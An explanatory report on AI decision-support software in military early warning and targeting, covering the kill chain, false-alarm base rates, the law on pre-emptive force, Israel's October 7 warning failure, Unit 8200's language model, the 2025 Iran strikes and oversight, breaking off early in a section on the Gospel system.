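# Military AI for early warning and pre-emptive targeting: doctrine and oversight

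## How warning and targeting software works, and the law on striking first

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn of attacks and to choose what to strike. Early warning means detecting signs that an enemy is preparing an attack, or has begun one, in time to respond. Targeting means selecting people, vehicles and buildings and matching weapons to them. Governments that use AI for these jobs generally insist that a person still gives the order. Software that gathers information, ranks it or makes recommendations, while a human formally decides, is called a decision-support system. The US military uses one such system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

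When a state plans to strike first, warning and targeting become part of the same process. A pre-emptive strike aims to forestall an enemy attack that the striking state believes is imminent. A preventive strike aims to remove a threat that may mature later, though no attack is imminent. Some states go further and adopt threat suppression, a policy of destroying an enemy's capability early instead of relying on deterrence or waiting for an attack. Under that policy, a warning also begins the selection of targets, so it matters a great deal how certain the warning must be.

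### From sensor to strike

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American version in detail. The Pentagon has since revised it. Citing a Bloomberg report on internal documents, Amoussou (2026) writes in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the department approved a new text in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in designating targets. The 2018 manual is therefore still a good guide to the steps, but is less reliable on how much of each step is now automated.

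Suppose a satellite photographs a long vehicle, possibly a missile launcher, beside a warehouse. Intelligence staff chose that area after studying how the enemy's forces operate, and included it in their collection plan. Requests for sensors have generally exceeded the number available, so other areas go unwatched. Software can cue a second sensor when a first one detects something, but it has no data from areas that no sensor covered.

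The next step is fusion, which merges the photograph with other data about the same spot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation platform, which combines satellite pictures, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Software matches these by place and time far faster than a team of analysts could. People still have to judge whether two reports are independent or repeat the same rumour.

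Detection models then analyse the merged data. A computer-vision model might label the vehicle a launcher and attach a score, and a rule that a user wrote in advance might send out an alert. The likely mistakes depend on the kind of data, so somebody has to know which ones to look for. Wood and colleagues give the example of a tool from the company Primer that translates and summarises Russian speech. If its training neglected a local dialect, the tool could flag a harmless expression as suspicious.

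The software usually gives the analyst a ranking. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system that combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, images of concealed vehicles and civilians' posts about unusual military movement. It returns a prioritized list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. The analyst picks one target, and a vehicle ranked fortieth may never be reviewed by a human.

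After a person or place is picked out, it must go through target development before it becomes a target. Staff identify it, establish its military character and prepare it for approval, building an electronic folder of evidence. In an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder has to show that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store. The manual discussed in that article, an instruction from the Joint Chiefs, warned that a lack of due diligence at this stage could have "negative strategic repercussions" (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*).

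The 2018 doctrine provides for two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the folder describes the target correctly. Vetting is optional, and commanders request it for targets that staff could easily mischaracterise or that may also have a civilian use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. In validation, a board or similar body checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Software can fill a folder and search that list in seconds, but it relies on people to keep the list up to date.

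Calculation has its longest history in weapon matching, which the military calls weaponeering. Models predict the damage from the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's angle and height of release. Staff also estimate civilian harm. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case, new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system offers one and displays a warning that the available bomb has a larger blast radius. People must then weigh the target's possible escape against the extra risk to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that such estimates apply to the conditions they assume, and that fairly minor variations can make them inaccurate.

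A military lawyer then advises on the law and the rules of engagement, and the commander decides. Where civilians may die, the doctrine forbids deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" or on casualty estimates alone. Cases above set levels of expected harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Human approval is a person's formal authorisation of the recommended target or strike, whether the commander spent an hour or ten seconds on the folder.

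Software can compare images taken before and after the strike. Staff use the initial assessment to confirm whether the weapon hit and to estimate the damage roughly. They do not generally recommend a second attack on that basis, though they may after a confirmed miss. Finding out who was in the warehouse takes other evidence and usually more time.

This describes planned, or "deliberate", targeting. For targets that turn up during the current day's operations, the same doctrine uses a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The standards of diligence are formally the same, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about such a target before a strike. If one aircraft carries both sensor and weapon, coordination and approval can be "much abbreviated". A launcher that may fire within the hour belongs in this category, so a pre-emptive strike tends to follow the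 sequence with the least checking.

The case for automation is strongest when there is little time to decide. One interviewee told CBS News that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept and with what. This argument is persuasive for shooting down missiles already in the air, but weaker for striking a warehouse that might hold civilians. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that concern from a hearing in Washington.

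### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes these weapons from decision support systems by what they do and when they are used in the targeting process. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, where they carry out a decision that people made earlier in general terms. Decision support systems can be used in almost any phase, and a person has to act on their output before anyone is harmed. Autonomous weapons do not necessarily contain AI, since some definitions include landmines.

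The distinction is less firm in the field. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot air-defence system, which uses the same hardware in two modes. In manual mode an operator decides whether to fire at what the system has detected, and in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Wood and colleagues describe another mixed case, "last mile" autonomy, in which a drone completes its attack alone after jamming cuts its radio link. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapons" means.

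Officers tend to distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, as commanders do in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The distinction makes their intent clear, but it leaves out how much the software has, in practice, already decided by the time a commander sees its recommendation.

The same model can present the vehicle by the warehouse to the same officer in two ways, and each asks the officer to answer a different question. One screen might read "launcher, 87%" above an approval button. Another might show the same photograph with two readings, launcher or crane truck, and the evidence for each. The first screen also makes refusal harder, since the officer has to find a reason for it. Engineers have already removed most of the alternatives months earlier by choosing, for example, which features count as typical of a launcher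 or how high a score has to be before it appears. Psychologists call the effect of presentation framing. They call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking automation bias, and experiments have measured it in several settings.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, question the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, when it may weaken it. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that if the system delivers a finished target profile without the underlying facts, even a conscientious operator may be unable to make the contextual judgement that the law requires. In Blanchard and Bruun's worst case, the operator passively approves whatever the system recommends, and the decision support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon.

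Defenders of current practice reply that AI is used early in the process and people check its output later. An article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argues that the Israeli military's procedures confine the systems to intelligence gathering, which is followed by corroboration and legal review. Later reviewers can catch the software's errors if they consult sources it never touched, but if they rely on the same material it compiled, they are mostly checking whether that material is consistent with itself.

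Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* summarises the view of the technology's proponents, who expect faster processing to reduce human error and civilian harm. Better estimates of who is near a target could plausibly do that. But the paper also cites reports from Gaza, which suggest that using such systems to speed up targeting can encourage reliance on unverified output.

### False alarms and the threshold for striking

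Early-warning software faces a difficulty that better engineering reduces but rarely removes: the event it looks for almost never happens. Take a model that catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. Suppose a real attack comes once in ten years, or 3,650 days. Over that period the model can expect to flag the real attack 0.99 times. It will also raise an alarm on 1% of the other 3,649 days, which is about 36.5 times. The chance that any given alarm is right is therefore

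0.99 / (0.99 + 36.49) ≈ 2.6%.

The alarm raises the chance of an attack that day almost a hundredfold from 1 in 3,650, or 0.027%, but it is still wrong about 97 times in 100. An officer who hears "99% accurate" and concludes that an attack is 99% certain has confused the share of attacks that trigger an alarm with the share of alarms that are caused by an attack.

If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm that day, the probability of attack rises sharply, to about 73%. But if both systems use the same satellite feed, the second alarm may add almost no evidence.

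Whether 2.6% is enough to act on depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability of an attack, C_F the cost of striking in error and C_M the cost of a missed attack. Assume for simplicity that a correct strike costs nothing and that the only alternative is to wait. Striking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, since it goes wrong only when no attack was coming. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C_M. Striking is cheaper when

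(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M, that is, when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

| How much worse a missed attack is than a mistaken strike | Probability needed to strike | Does the 2.6% alarm suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | No |
| 10 times worse | 9.1% | No |
| 100 times worse | 1.0% | Yes |
| 1,000 times worse | 0.1% | Yes |

The formula favours striking on an alarm once the ratio exceeds about 37. Between the second and third rows, the only change is in how much harm leaders think a missed attack would do; the alarms are as unreliable as before. Threat suppression works this way. A government that has resolved never again to absorb a first blow sets C_M very high, so an alarm that would once have led analysts to check further now justifies an attack. A government that strictly followed the rule would strike in error about 36 times in ten years. Above a ratio of 3,649, the formula favours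 striking on an ordinary day without consulting the warning system at all, which is a policy of preventive war.

American doctrine describes a similar trade-off. For "time-sensitive" targets, such as mobile missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to balance the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of leaving the target alone. They add that in a major war, a commander may be able to accept more risk to civilians in order to attack weapons of mass destruction more quickly. The passage concerns targets in a conflict already under way and does not authorise starting one.

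The most important thing the formula leaves out is the range of options between striking and doing nothing. A government can put its air defences on alert, disperse its aircraft, move civilians into shelters, send another drone to look or telephone the other side. Suppose a mistaken strike does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 100, while going on alert always does 0.1 but reduces the harm from a real attack to 20. If the probability of an attack is 2.6%, the expected harm is about 2.6 from waiting, 1.0 from striking and 0.6 from going on alert. Including the alert option raises the threshold for striking from 1% to about 4.3%, which is above the 2.6% probability in this case. The numbers are invented, but they show why an argument for striking based on only two choices deserves suspicion.

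The calculation's other omissions also tend to make striking look better than it is. Even a strike on an enemy that was about to attack may miss some of the launchers, and it may start the war it was meant to limit. Waiting an hour may bring better evidence. An enemy that knows its neighbour will strike at a 1% probability of attack has a reason to attack sooner, so the policy changes the rate of attack that the calculation treats as fixed. Nobody can know that a model catches 99% of attacks when real ones come once a decade, so engineers have to estimate that figure from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars.

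### The law on striking first

Two bodies of law apply, and a state can comply with one while breaking the other. The law on the use of force governs whether a state may attack. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how each side fights, whoever started it.

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a state must wait for the attack to begin. Those who read the article strictly say it must, citing the word "occurs", while others take "inherent" to preserve an older customary right to act against an imminent attack.

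The usual source for that older right is the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed from Canada into American territory and destroyed a steamboat that was supplying rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also required that the response not be excessive. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice expressly left open whether anticipatory self-defence is lawful. In 2004, a high-level panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it. The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes well over half of the UN's members, rejected that reading.

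Those who accept anticipatory self-defence disagree about what "imminent" means. On the narrow view, the attack must be moments away. A broader view, which Britain's attorney general endorsed in 2017, also considers how probable and how grave the attack is and whether there will be a later chance to stop it. Warning software fits the broader view fairly well, since it produces probabilities and can show that a launcher is about to disappear. But neither view makes the test a calculation of expected cost. In the formula, a large enough C_M outweighs almost any doubt. Under the *Caroline* test, a 2.6% chance of attack is still only a possibility, however terrible the attack would be, and a state with time to go on alert still has a choice of means.

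Preventive war has far less support. The 2002 US National Security Strategy argued for adapting the concept of imminence to threats from terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction, even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Most international lawyers rejected the argument because a right to attack whatever may become dangerous has no obvious limit. In 1981, the Security Council had unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel defended as self-defence against a future nuclear threat.

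Once fighting has begun, the main rules on targeting come from Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, though both accept much of its content as customary law. Under the duty of distinction in Article 48, the parties must direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 of the Protocol, which is unrelated to Article 51 of the Charter, forbids attacks on civilians. Its proportionality rule also bars an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Neither the Protocol nor customary law sets a numerical threshold for "excessive".

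A building's legal status can change from one week to the next. The Joint Chiefs' legal appendix gives the example of a school, which may become a military objective if enemy troops occupy it and may cease to be one if they leave. An attack based on an old database entry can therefore be unlawful even if the entry was correct when it was made.

Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong, and warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit. The word "plan" extends these duties to staff who rely on a ranked list long before a commander gives final approval.

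Article 36 of the same Protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The requirement plainly covers autonomous weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun explain that it is less clear whether it covers decision-support software. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that software which influences how forces use their weapons is a "method" of warfare and needs a review, but states have not yet addressed the question systematically.

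## Israel's missed warning of October 2023 and its turn to prevention

Israel has relied on early warning since the 1950s because it could not afford to keep a large army permanently mobilised. David Ben-Gurion, its first prime minister, reasoned that a small country whose soldiers were mostly reservists had to deter its neighbours most of the time and win quickly when deterrence failed. Its intelligence services had to detect preparations for an attack early enough for the army to call up the reserves, which took a day or two. Israelis summarise this security concept as deterrence, early warning and decisive victory.

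Israel's warning failed in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur. Military Intelligence had settled on a theory, which Israelis still call the *conceptzia*, that Egypt would not fight until it had a stronger air force and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) recounts that the official commission of inquiry found Israel already had intelligence that gave ample warning. Analysts had explained it away because it did not fit the theory.

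Israel meant to meet some threats with preventive strikes rather than wait for warning of an attack. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before Iraq had started it up. Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that Israel would let no enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, and in 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria on the same principle. Defenders of the 1981 raid point out that Iraq never got a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argued that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret effort, which the 1991 Gulf War interrupted.

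In the 2010s the army added what it called the "campaign between the wars", a long series of limited air strikes, mostly in Syria, against Iranian forces and weapons on their way to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The strikes were meant to slow the enemy's build-up without starting a full war. Gadi Eisenkot, chief of staff from 2015 to 2019, told the New York Times in 2019 that Israel had struck thousands of targets in the campaign. But Israel believed that Hamas, the Islamist group that has ruled Gaza since 2007, was deterred. Between 2021 and 2023 it avoided attacking Hamas operatives during rounds of fighting with a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*.

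### The plan and the night before

Israel had a version of Hamas's attack plan five years before Hamas carried it out. Ynetnews dates the first, fairly conceptual version to 2018 and a detailed operational one to May 2022. The army code-named the plan Jericho Wall. Hanauer and Connell, who worked largely from press reports, describe a 40-page document in which drones knock out cameras and communications before fighters attack bases and villages on a sabbath or a Jewish holiday. The attackers struck on 7 October 2023, which was both, killing nearly 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

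Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build. The Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022 and sent no reinforcements. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he learned of the plan only after the war began. In Southern Command's worst case for a surprise assault, several dozen attackers would cross at six to eight points. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reported that Hamas had more than 60 routes.

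A few junior people read the evidence correctly. In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, reported that Hamas's elite battalions were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages, in preparation for war. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called her scenario "completely imaginary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she tried again in late September, he put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday. The young women who watched the border cameras had also reported the drills, but their superiors had dismissed the drills as a show. The army set up "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, but when they reported at the end of September they largely agreed with it.

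Around 9 p.m. on 6 October, according to a timeline in The Jerusalem Post, the army learned that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards, which would give them better reception inside Israel. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, later counted 45 cards. Its agents discounted them because a similar number had been activated in the same season a year earlier. At 1 a.m. the agency noted emergency preparations by Hamas but judged that the group did not want an escalation. At 3:03 it told the other security branches that the SIM cards and other signs could point to an attack.

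Army investigators counted five warning signs that night, including suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a plausible explanation for each, usually that the same thing had happened before. The signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert. Halevi and the head of Southern Command left the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers at holiday readiness, and intelligence officers were reluctant to warn the troops in case Hamas noticed and worked out how Israel was listening. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day, but the attack began at 6:29 a.m.

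### Was it a failure of detection?

Hanauer and Connell write that October 7 did not represent a systemic failure of collection, and blame leaders who would not accept the connections their own analysts had made. Zitun, in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, quotes army investigators who similarly say that Military Intelligence had created "an illusion of certainty" and looked for explanations that fitted its existing view. In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph goes further. He says that in 1973 many people inside Military Intelligence warned of danger and their chief ignored them, while in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong.

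But Israel's intelligence on Hamas had gaps. Unit 8200 had concentrated for years on senior Hamas leaders and deliberately did not follow lower-ranking commanders, so it missed most of that night's communications as the number of people who knew about the attack grew from dozens to thousands. Hanauer and Connell cite reports that the unit had cut its Gaza staff in 2021, paused collection there overnight and at weekends, and stopped intercepting Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered this a waste of effort. The army had closed the unit that read Arabic social media. The Shin Bet had few informants in Gaza after Hamas uncovered a botched Israeli operation there in 2018.

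These gaps followed from the belief that Hamas was deterred. Officers who held it saw no reason to have someone listen to a platoon commander's radio on a Friday night, and the resulting silence then looked like evidence that nothing was happening. Much of the intelligence Israel did collect in Gaza covered bases, tunnels and rocket launch sites in detail. Hanauer and Connell say this information was valuable mainly for choosing targets and revealed little about what Hamas's leaders intended. Good targeting intelligence therefore does not ensure that an army will know when it is about to be attacked.

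Technology on the border encouraged the same confidence. Israel had spent about $1.5 billion on a wall with sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Hamas cut the power to the sensors or destroyed them, but even a working system would have given only a few minutes' notice.

Better software could plausibly have helped most with combining reports from different units. Hanan Gefen, a former commander of Unit 8200, told Lappin in *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'* that reports from the Shin Bet, surveillance and other units came in separately and that nobody combined them. The army's investigators thought a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. A system that put the SIM cards, the rocket movements and the unusual quiet on the border on one screen would have addressed this directly. A language model could also have compared months of reports from the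 sentries with the steps in the Jericho Wall document, but somebody would have had to request that comparison, and nobody had ordered analysts to make it.

An anomaly detector, which flags departures from past patterns, looks less promising because it would have learned from the same history that reassured the officers. If SIM cards come on before harmless exercises about as often as before attacks, their activation is almost no evidence of an attack, and a well-calibrated model would have given it little weight. The history was also misleading. Israel learned during the war that Hamas had come close to carrying out its plan at least twice, around holidays in 2022 and 2023, and neither the Shin Bet nor Military Intelligence had noticed at the time. Those days would have been labelled "no attack" in a training set, so the model would have learned to treat any preparations on them as harmless.

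No software could have analysed conversations that Unit 8200 had not recorded. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Roni Numa, a retired general investigating the army's handling of the plan, said he was shocked that serious people had believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. Even with an accurate transcript, a reader who does not know Hamas may be unable to tell whether a commander is boasting.

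### From deterrence to removing threats

The army drew a broad lesson from the inquiries it released in February 2025. An official told Lappin that "we cannot allow a threat to develop near the border", and that the army must put removing a threat ahead of temporary quiet. This doctrine of threat suppression had already shaped operations. After Syria's government fell in December 2024, Israel struck the country's military sites several hundred times within about two days. It destroyed aircraft, ships and missile stocks that a future government might have used, though it did not claim that anyone was about to use them.

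Israeli intelligence failed to give adequate warning in 1973 and again in 2023, after fifty years of training officers not to repeat the mistake. Defenders of the turn to prevention argue that a country that can be overrun in a morning should not rest its safety on getting the next warning right. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has said that a country should believe enemies who vow to destroy it and stop them when they build the weapons to do so.

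Israeli critics doubt that force can prevent threats indefinitely. Ami Ayalon, a former head of the Shin Bet, has argued for years that Israelis will have security only when Palestinians have hope, and that killing an organisation's fighters does little to reduce recruitment. Milshtein, who once headed the Palestinian affairs department in Military Intelligence, attributes both the 1973 and 2023 surprises to groupthink, contempt for the enemy and greater confidence in technology than in cultural understanding. Striking early corrects none of these problems. Analysts must still judge which capabilities will become dangerous and how an enemy intends to use them, but they must do so sooner and with less evidence. If they are wrong again, their mistake could lead Israel to launch an unnecessary attack.

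The investigators' account of the night also supports the more modest reform of lowering the threshold for an alert. They concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources. Recalling the battalion commanders from leave and waking the garrison would have done little harm, even if the alarm had been false. October 7 is much weaker evidence for lowering the threshold for bombing, since these measures were available and nobody tried them.

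### Unit 8200's language model

The army has responded to the failure partly with more AI, though most of what outsiders know about this comes from leaks and a few public talks. According to Zitun, Shlomi Binder, who took over Military Intelligence in 2024, adopted recommendations to revise its warning models and expand its collection units. The term "warning models" may cover lists of indicators as well as software.

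The best-documented tool is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was training the model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations from the occupied territories. A former military intelligence technologist who said he had overseen the project had publicly described part of it. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had deployed it.

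Such a tool is attractive for early warning because the unit receives far more Arabic speech than its linguists can hear, much of it in dialects that commercial models handle badly. An analyst could ask in Hebrew what people in one neighbourhood had said about a holiday and get an answer drawn from thousands of calls. Such systems can also amplify biases and make mistakes, according to experts cited in the Guardian's account, which the Irish Examiner carried as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. The New York Times reported in April 2025, citing Israeli officers, that an earlier Arabic chatbot had trouble with slang and had once returned pictures of pipes to someone asking about guns.

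Most of the conversations in the training data are about everyday life, and because attackers are so rare, a model that searches such conversations for signs of danger will flag many innocent people. The harm to people under surveillance depends as much on what an officer does with a suspicion as on the error rate, which the army has not published. An arrest or a place on a target list (the subject of the controversy over AI in Gaza) may be harder to undo than an extra patrol. Microsoft, which had stored some of the unit's intercepts, withdrew certain services from it in September 2025.

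No public evidence shows that the model has ever warned of an attack. It is also unclear whether the unit has replaced the skills it lost. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that, before the war, Unit 8200 had shifted towards engineers and data scientists at the expense of Arabic specialists, and that some former officers thought this had weakened its ability to warn. Numa's complaint about speech-to-text suggests the same problem.

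### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Netanyahu called the operation pre-emptive. He said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. The army said that it had intelligence of secret work on weapon components and that Iran was nearing a point of no return.

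Parts of this were well supported. The International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and the day before the attack the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The enriched uranium was evidence of Iran's capability, but the evidence that Iran intended to build a nuclear weapon was weaker. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had testified that Iran was not building one, and after the strikes began the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. President Trump said that Gabbard was wrong.

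A few days into the war, the Associated Press reported on how AI was used in the preparation, citing an anonymous Israeli intelligence officer who had worked on target selection. The officer said that analysts had used recent AI tools since October 2024 to sift large amounts of data quickly, and that they sorted potential targets into groups such as leadership, military and infrastructure. Staff had compiled details of where Iranian generals worked and spent their free time. Everything the officer described was target development. The judgement that Iran was about to build a bomb seems to have come from people reading intelligence about a small number of laboratories and scientists, and nothing in the account suggests that software produced it.

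The tools may still have influenced the decision indirectly. A plan to kill dozens of commanders in their homes on the first night depends on knowing where all of them are at once, and that information goes out of date within days. When analysts can assemble it, leaders have a stronger argument for attacking immediately, whether or not the threat has changed. Israel's intelligence on Iran, like its intelligence on Hamas before 2023, was strong on locations and weak on intentions, though Israel used the intelligence on Iran for an attack it chose to start.

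Lawyers argued mainly over imminence. Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, concluded that the strikes were unlawful even on a fairly generous reading of anticipatory self-defence, since there was little evidence that Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. The United States and Iran had also scheduled another round of nuclear talks for 15 June, which made it harder to claim that no alternative remained. Supporters of a "last window of opportunity" test reply that a state need not wait for a finished bomb if by then it would be too late to stop its use. That argument still depends on showing that the enemy probably intends to use the bomb.

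Israel's government also argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran and that the June operation was one more phase of it. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024 and had armed the groups fighting it. On this view, whether an Iranian attack was imminent would be largely irrelevant. Critics answer that the last direct exchange had ended almost eight months earlier. If any past clash keeps a conflict open for that long, a state with a hostile neighbour will seldom need to show that an attack is coming.

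The war lasted twelve days. Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel, and Iran's government reported more than a thousand deaths in Iran. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing three nuclear sites. Much of the damage was severe, but inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was, and another war followed in 2026.

### Who can examine the warning system

So far the army and the Shin Bet have mostly investigated themselves. The army gave summaries to the press in February 2025 but did not publish the full inquiry, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). The Shin Bet published its main findings a week later and criticised the government's policy of buying calm with Hamas. Netanyahu's office replied that the agency's chief had failed to wake him on the night of the attack.

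A panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials, Lappin reported in November 2025. It blamed the General Staff, Military Intelligence and the commands in the south, and the chief of staff ruled that several officers bore command responsibility. In September 2026 the army confirmed that it had released the Gaza Division's intelligence officer from service. Numa, whose mandate covers the military but not politicians, was still investigating in July 2026.

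In a statement about the SIM cards, quoted by JNS, the army said that some of the overnight signs came from technological tools whose workings it could not describe. It may have good reasons for withholding those details, but without them, outsiders reading the army's investigation of itself cannot judge whether a tool missed something or an officer ignored it.

Israel's State Comptroller, the public auditor Matanyahu Englman, tried to go further. In June 2026 the High Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority, and several audits had to stop, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Englman exceeded authority in October 7 probe, High Court rules*. Bandel (2026), in a Hebrew report on the ruling, put the number of affected reports at four. One judge held that the comptroller may not examine policy and strategy. A few days before the ruling, Englman had complained about a proposal to drop the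 chapter on responsibility, which he said he had refused (Walla, 2026). He was able to publish on narrower matters, such as the evacuation of casualties. By October his former post was vacant, and Ynetnews' *Warnings ignored* (2026) found that earlier comptrollers' warnings on many subjects had gone unheeded because the office cannot enforce them.

A subcommittee of the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, oversees the intelligence services, mostly in secret. Its members can question generals about warning tools, but the public rarely learns the answers.

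A state commission of inquiry could do more, because the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members and it can summon witnesses and make recommendations about individuals. Netanyahu opposed one for three years, saying that its conclusions would be written in advance, and proposed a body appointed by politicians instead. His government never passed the law to create that body, and told the High Court in July 2026 that it had lacked the time (Bandel, 2026, *Government tells High Court it 'didn't have time' to pass October 7*).

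The election of October 2026 changed the majority in the Knesset. On 25 November it voted 65 to 50 for a state commission of inquiry in a preliminary reading, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). Eisenkot, the former chief of staff who had run the campaign between the wars, had promised a commission during the election and was trying to form a government. The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7* reports that the commission's five members would examine events from August 2014 to January 2026. That period includes the cuts at Unit 8200, the wartime use of AI and the June 2025 strikes, but the bill concerns the massacre and the war that followed and does not single out any of these. The bill needs three more readings. The commission would then have up to a year to publish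 an interim report.

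## The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Two decision-support systems account for most of the controversy over AI in the Gaza war. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes places to strike, such as tunnels, rocket launchers and houses. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli army publicised the Gospel in November 2023 but disputes most of what journalists have written about Lavender.

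Nearly all the inside accounts are anonymous, partly because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. The journalist Yuval Abraham broke both stories for +972 Magazine and Local Call. He relied on seven current and former members of the intelligence community for the Gospel story, in November 2023, and on six officers who had served in the war for the Lavender story, in April 2024. The New York Times and The Washington Post followed in December 2024 with sources of their own.

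### Proposing buildings and equipment

The army built the Gospel because it kept running out of targets. Officers recalled that after about three weeks of the 2014 war and ten days of the 2021 war, the air force had no targets of military value left. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff until January 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 a day, according to +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*.

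According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald, the Gospel is software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. Analysts use it to query "the pool", a store of intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data. One image-recognition model searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging over buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

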